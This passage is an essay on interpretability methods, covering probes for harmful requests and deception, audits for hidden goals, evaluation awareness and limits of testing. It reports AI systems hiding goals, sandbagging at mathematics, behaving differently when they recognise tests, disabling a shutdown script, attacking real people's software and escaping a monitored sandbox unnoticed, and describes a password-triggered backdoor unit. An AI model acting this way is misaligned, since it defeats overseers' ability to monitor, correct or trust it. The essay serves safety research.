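In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose that a model of the brain should match the brain in both its behaviour and its internal representations. People's brains differ too, so the model's representations need only be as close to a brain's as one brain's are to another's. This test is less demanding than Harnad's T4 because its internal comparison covers only patterns of activity.

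The internal half of the test is difficult to apply to brains. Neuroscientists can usually record only a small fraction of the neurons, the recordings are noisy, and nobody can return a brain to an earlier state to repeat an experiment exactly. He and colleagues show how much a missing recording can matter. They tried to measure integrated information, which expresses how far a system works as a whole instead of as separate parts, in networks of four units. When one unit was unrecorded, the uncertainty in one case covered at least 84% of the possible range, no matter how much data they collected.

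The same comparison is easy for artificial networks because researchers can record and change every activation, but they still have to decide what counts as a match. Zhong et al. and Moisescu-Pareja et al. examined the same two trained networks with full access to both, and disagreed about whether the networks used the same method.

Feather and colleagues allow for individual differences, and researchers can make a similar allowance for networks by training several from different random starting points and measuring how much they vary. That would be sensible for an explanation of how networks of a certain kind usually perform a task, but it is too generous for an explanation of one particular network. If some of these networks need two heads to carry an answer and others need three, an explanation with two heads would be within the normal range but wrong about a network that needs three.

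## When is reading internal states enough?

Many practical uses of interpretability concern a single internal state or a single risk, and don't require an explanation detailed enough to rebuild the network. Someone who only wants to know if a model is lying doesn't need to know whether it takes two attention heads or three to carry an answer. The reading still has to be correct, but what counts as correct depends on what it is for.

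### Catching dangerous requests

Google uses probes to watch for people asking its language model, Gemini, to help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the research behind these probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Such a probe only has to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, so it can rely on information that the network never uses, like c in the three-bit network.

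The probe does need to keep working on the requests it receives in practice. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short requests and conversations, then tested them on attacks buried in as many as a million word fragments of ordinary code. Their simplest probe computes a weighted sum at each word fragment and averages the results. If 100 fragments about an attack score +10 each and 900,000 fragments of code score −1 each, the average is almost −1, so the probe treats the request as harmless. Taking the highest score instead would catch the attack, but one unusual fragment of code could cause a false alarm. The design they selected averages the scores within each run of ten fragments and takes the highest average.

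| Detector | False alarms on long harmless requests | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all scores | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Highest scores (20-part version) | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 38.5% |
| Highest average over ten fragments | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

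The simplest probe misses nearly all the long attacks, which testing it only on short ones would not have revealed. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on the disguised attacks, but it costs more than 10,000 times as much to run as a probe. Kramár and colleagues therefore used the probe for the clear cases and Gemini for the uncertain ones, about 8%. The combination seemed to make fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

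Researchers had hoped that sparse autoencoders would make detectors more robust, because a probe that relies on a few meaningful features might ignore accidental patterns in its training data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no questions about text, such as whether a headline came from a front page. For each question, the researchers tried five ordinary kinds of probe and chose whichever did best on examples held back from training. They then repeated the selection with probes that read an autoencoder's features added to the options. One of the added probes was chosen for 14 of the 113 questions, and the chosen probes' average score on new examples fell slightly. Adding the autoencoder probes also didn't help on average when examples were scarce or mostly had the same answer.

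For eight of the questions, Kantamneni and colleagues also tested the probes on a different kind of text from the training text. Ordinary probes generally performed better than those that used the autoencoder. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a language not used in the training sentences. The autoencoder probe relied on eight features, including one labelled as concerning materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature for mentions of living rooms improved the result a little, so the readable features helped to diagnose the failure, although they hadn't prevented it.

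### Catching lies

Deception is harder to detect, because the same sentence can be a lie from one speaker and an honest mistake from another. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish deceptive arguments from honest ones. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion weights, reached 70% to 80% accuracy on models with more than 7 billion, and exceeded 90% on versions trained to reason. The researchers also found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that revealed deception, depending on the model, so there may be no single "lying" direction.

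A common score for such probes is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest statement. Guessing gives 50%. A probe with a high AUC can still miss many lies when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) ran transcripts of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations for signs that the agent had falsified something. The AUC was 97.9%, but with false alarms allowed on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 56.8% of the sessions that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. Even at the 2% rate, an honest session of 20 turns would set off at least one false alarm about a third of the time, assuming the errors were unrelated.

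This probe reads a second model's reaction to a transcript, so it can detect only lies that the transcript reveals. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) wanted to catch other lies too. They defined their target narrowly, as a statement that the model believes is false, and collected 163,016 training transcripts in which the text or common knowledge shows whether the assistant is telling the truth. To test a new transcript, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in the answer as "Yes" and then as "No", and compare their probe's scores for the two.

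Hollinsworth and colleagues ran one test on AI agents that secretly worked on a second task while doing the user's task. The best probe had an AUC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best language model that monitored only the agent's actions. The gap was wider at a false-alarm rate of 1%, where the best probe of one large model flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a strong monitor did. But they chose the thresholds on the test data, so a threshold fixed in advance might cause more false alarms.

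They also asked models from Chinese developers about politically sensitive subjects, on which these models often repeat the government's position. A monitor with similar training might not flag the answers. On every model except the smallest, all the probes distinguished false answers from truthful ones with an AUC of at least 98%.

### Looking for a hidden goal

An auditor wants to know whether a model has a goal its developers did not intend. Marks and colleagues (2025) set up a blind test of this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers, who didn't know the goal, tried to discover it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, describes the test and lists extracting a hidden goal among the tasks for which sparse autoencoders have proved useful. Sparse autoencoders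 are better suited to this task than to detection, because nobody can train a probe for a goal they haven't thought of.

An auditor reading internal states can tolerate many false leads, provided that the true goal is among them and there is a way to check each one. But an alarm that is wrong too often is useless, because someone has to deal with every alert.

Hollinsworth and colleagues studied an easier case, in which the auditor already suspects a particular goal and asks the model about it. They used eight fine-tuned versions of the language model Qwen, each with a hidden goal that it denied having. One made up citations when asked about AI safety. The probe had to distinguish these false denials from true denials of goals the model did not have. Its AUC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five models, 81% and 83% for two others, and 63% for the eighth, which was trained to deliberately do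 badly at mathematics.

A much simpler method did about as well as the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying. This requires only the model's output scores, and its median AUC was 91.3%, compared with the probe's 90.8%. As with the clock and pizza networks, the output scores revealed a difference that could not be seen from the answers alone.

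The result for the mathematics model is harder to interpret. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not have believed it had the goal, in which case its denial was not a lie. Activation oracles gave this explanation some support, and the probe's AUC rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the bad mathematics. They may be right, but researchers who explained every miss this way could never discover that their probe was faulty. Other evidence from 2026 is less favourable to internal methods. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, Cooney and colleagues found probes ineffective at detecting hidden goals, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that methods using a model's internals did not help an AI agent carry out audits.

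Hollinsworth and colleagues built the eighth model to expose a limit of their method. When told in its instructions that the user is an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, but it behaves normally when told that the user is on the free tier. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to enterprise customers, at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 2% of those to free users, which is no better than raising alarms at random. The weights were the same in both cases, so the model could still promote Bird Labs, but its activations gave little sign of this with free users. Activations show what a network is doing now, but its behaviour in other circumstances also depends on weights that may currently have no effect.

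### Models that recognise a test

AI companies also use internal readings in their system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of a behavioural audit, and a judge scored how far the model had treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more out of 10 meant that the readings connected this belief to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

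This goes further than a probe score because it concerns what the model does with the belief. But the connection is only an interpretation until an intervention confirms it. cheema complains that the system card gives little information about whether the belief made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

Anthropic had measured this for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The researchers found a direction v in its activations associated with recognising a test, and subtracted it:

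h′ = h − αv,

where h is the original activation vector and α sets the size of the change. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. For this purpose, finding a direction that correlates with test awareness isn't enough. The direction has to control that awareness and little else, since a large enough change to the activations could make a model misbehave for unrelated reasons. Changes of the same size in other directions provide a comparison.

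Newer models very often consider whether they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. The Chinese news service 凤凰网科技 gives figures from the report in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In 96% of the runs of one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

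A model that considers whether it is being tested won't necessarily behave differently, but some models seem to. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting but improper shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative.

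A model's statements about its situation are also unreliable. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the evaluation in simulation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum, in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or greater awareness of being tested.

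Behaviour in tests can't settle that disagreement. If a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 tests, we can normally be 95% confident that it does harm in fewer than 0.3% of similar cases, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure. This holds only if the tests are a fair sample of real use. If the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, we can't infer from the results how often it does harm in real use.

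Harnad's standard still holds in principle, because a network can detect a test only through its inputs. Two networks that match on every possible input therefore also match outside the laboratory. But researchers can only sample the inputs, and a model that can distinguish the sampled inputs from the rest undermines any standard that relies on them. Researchers also cannot always replay a real session, because an agent's actions affect its later inputs. If the agent under test acts differently from the original, the rest of the recording no longer matches its actions.

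A probe can run while people are using the model, so nobody has to build a convincing simulation of real use. Probes become more valuable as other forms of monitoring weaken. According to 凤凰网科技's account of the AISI report, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models were limited to problems of about six minutes. AISI also asked models to break out of a weakly protected simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. A version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs.

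### Should usefulness be the measure?

Nanda's team concluded that interpretability researchers should judge their work by whether it helps with tasks like these. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why the team had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had reduced their reconstruction error, but couldn't say what a smaller error would let anyone do. It learned more from practical tasks, such as testing whether autoencoder probes worked better on unfamiliar data.

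The team now recommends starting with a goal that matters for safety, choosing a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutting down took priority, it always complied, so they did not need to look at its activations.

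Partial readings can also help. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, summarised the hope as picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time and filling the gaps with other techniques. If that meant detecting any given concept 81% of the time, it would be very useful for catching ordinary faults, but less reassuring if training had favoured whatever the readings tend to miss.

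Critics doubt that researchers can choose the right tasks in advance. One reply to the team's article gives the hypothetical example of Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* calls the approach "quietly broken" and objects to judging interpretability by a chosen practical measure. The team itself warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, but miss strategic deception. It also accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though it thinks too many already do.

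A more basic objection is that success on a task covers only the situations in the task. Imagine a network that behaves well unless its input contains a particular 20-digit password. One of its units computes

k = ReLU(matches − 19),

where "matches" is the number of digits that agree with the password. For every other input, k is 0. A billion random guesses would have about one chance in 100 billion of including the password. On all the usual inputs, k never varies, so it carries no information for a probe to find and gives an autoencoder nothing to reconstruct. Someone who rebuilt the network from a description of its normal activity would leave the unit out, and the copy would pass every ordinary test of the capacity standard. But a person who understood the weights leading into and out of the unit could work out what it was for without ever knowing that the network had misbehaved.

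This is a good reason to want full reverse engineering, and small examples show what it can offer. OpenAI's researchers used their bracket-counting model's circuit to predict its mistakes on long lists, and the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues cover every possible input. But those proofs concern tiny networks. A partial explanation would also lose much of the benefit, because a network that is 90% explained could have the password unit in the other 10%. A detector, by contrast, can catch some attacks as soon as someone switches it on. Nanda's team has the better argument about what to do with today's models, but its critics are right that no collection of detectors provides a guarantee. The team doesn't rule out that more ambitious methods will eventually work.

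### When the amount of information is the question

For some purposes, Shannon's measure is exactly what researchers need. Two of Hollinsworth and colleagues' models denied having the same hidden goal, and only one of them was lying. If each model is equally likely to be the speaker and they use the same words, the text carries 0 bits about whether the denial is a lie. No monitor that reads only the text can do better than guess, however capable it is. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones. Let L be whether the denial is a lie and A whether the probe raises an alarm. Then

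I(L;A) = H(A) − H(A|L) ≈ 0.999 − 0.261 ≈ 0.74 bits.

The activations must therefore carry at least 0.74 bits that the words do not.

Information also matters when someone claims that one part of a network passes only a certain fact to another. In the circuit that closes quotation marks, an attention head reports whether the opening mark was single or double. With the made-up numbers used earlier, its output is +0.94 or −0.94 when there are nine other positions to attend to. With 99 others, the opening mark gets less of the attention, and the output is +0.60 or −0.60. If both lengths and both types of mark are equally common and unrelated, the output has four equally likely values and carries 2 bits, one about the type of mark and one about the length of the text. The description "reports the type of mark" is true but incomplete. In general, if T is the type of mark, S the whole text and Y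 the head's output, the head passes on nothing else only if

I(S;Y|T) = 0.

Whether later layers use the extra bit is a separate question, and sometimes it doesn't matter. If a hospital sends a model's activations to another company, patients will want to know whether anyone could recover their records from the activations, not whether the model needed those records. Researchers have recovered almost an entire passage from BERT's activations, so this is a reasonable worry.

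A failed probe can't rule out a leak, so engineers need an upper limit on how much information could leak. They can set one by restricting the channel. If one part of an AI system can send another only a yes or a no at fixed times, each message carries at most 1 bit, so the first part can't reliably pass on a random 128-bit password in fewer than 128 messages. The limit doesn't depend on what the messages mean, so it holds even if the two parts use a code no researcher has thought to look for.
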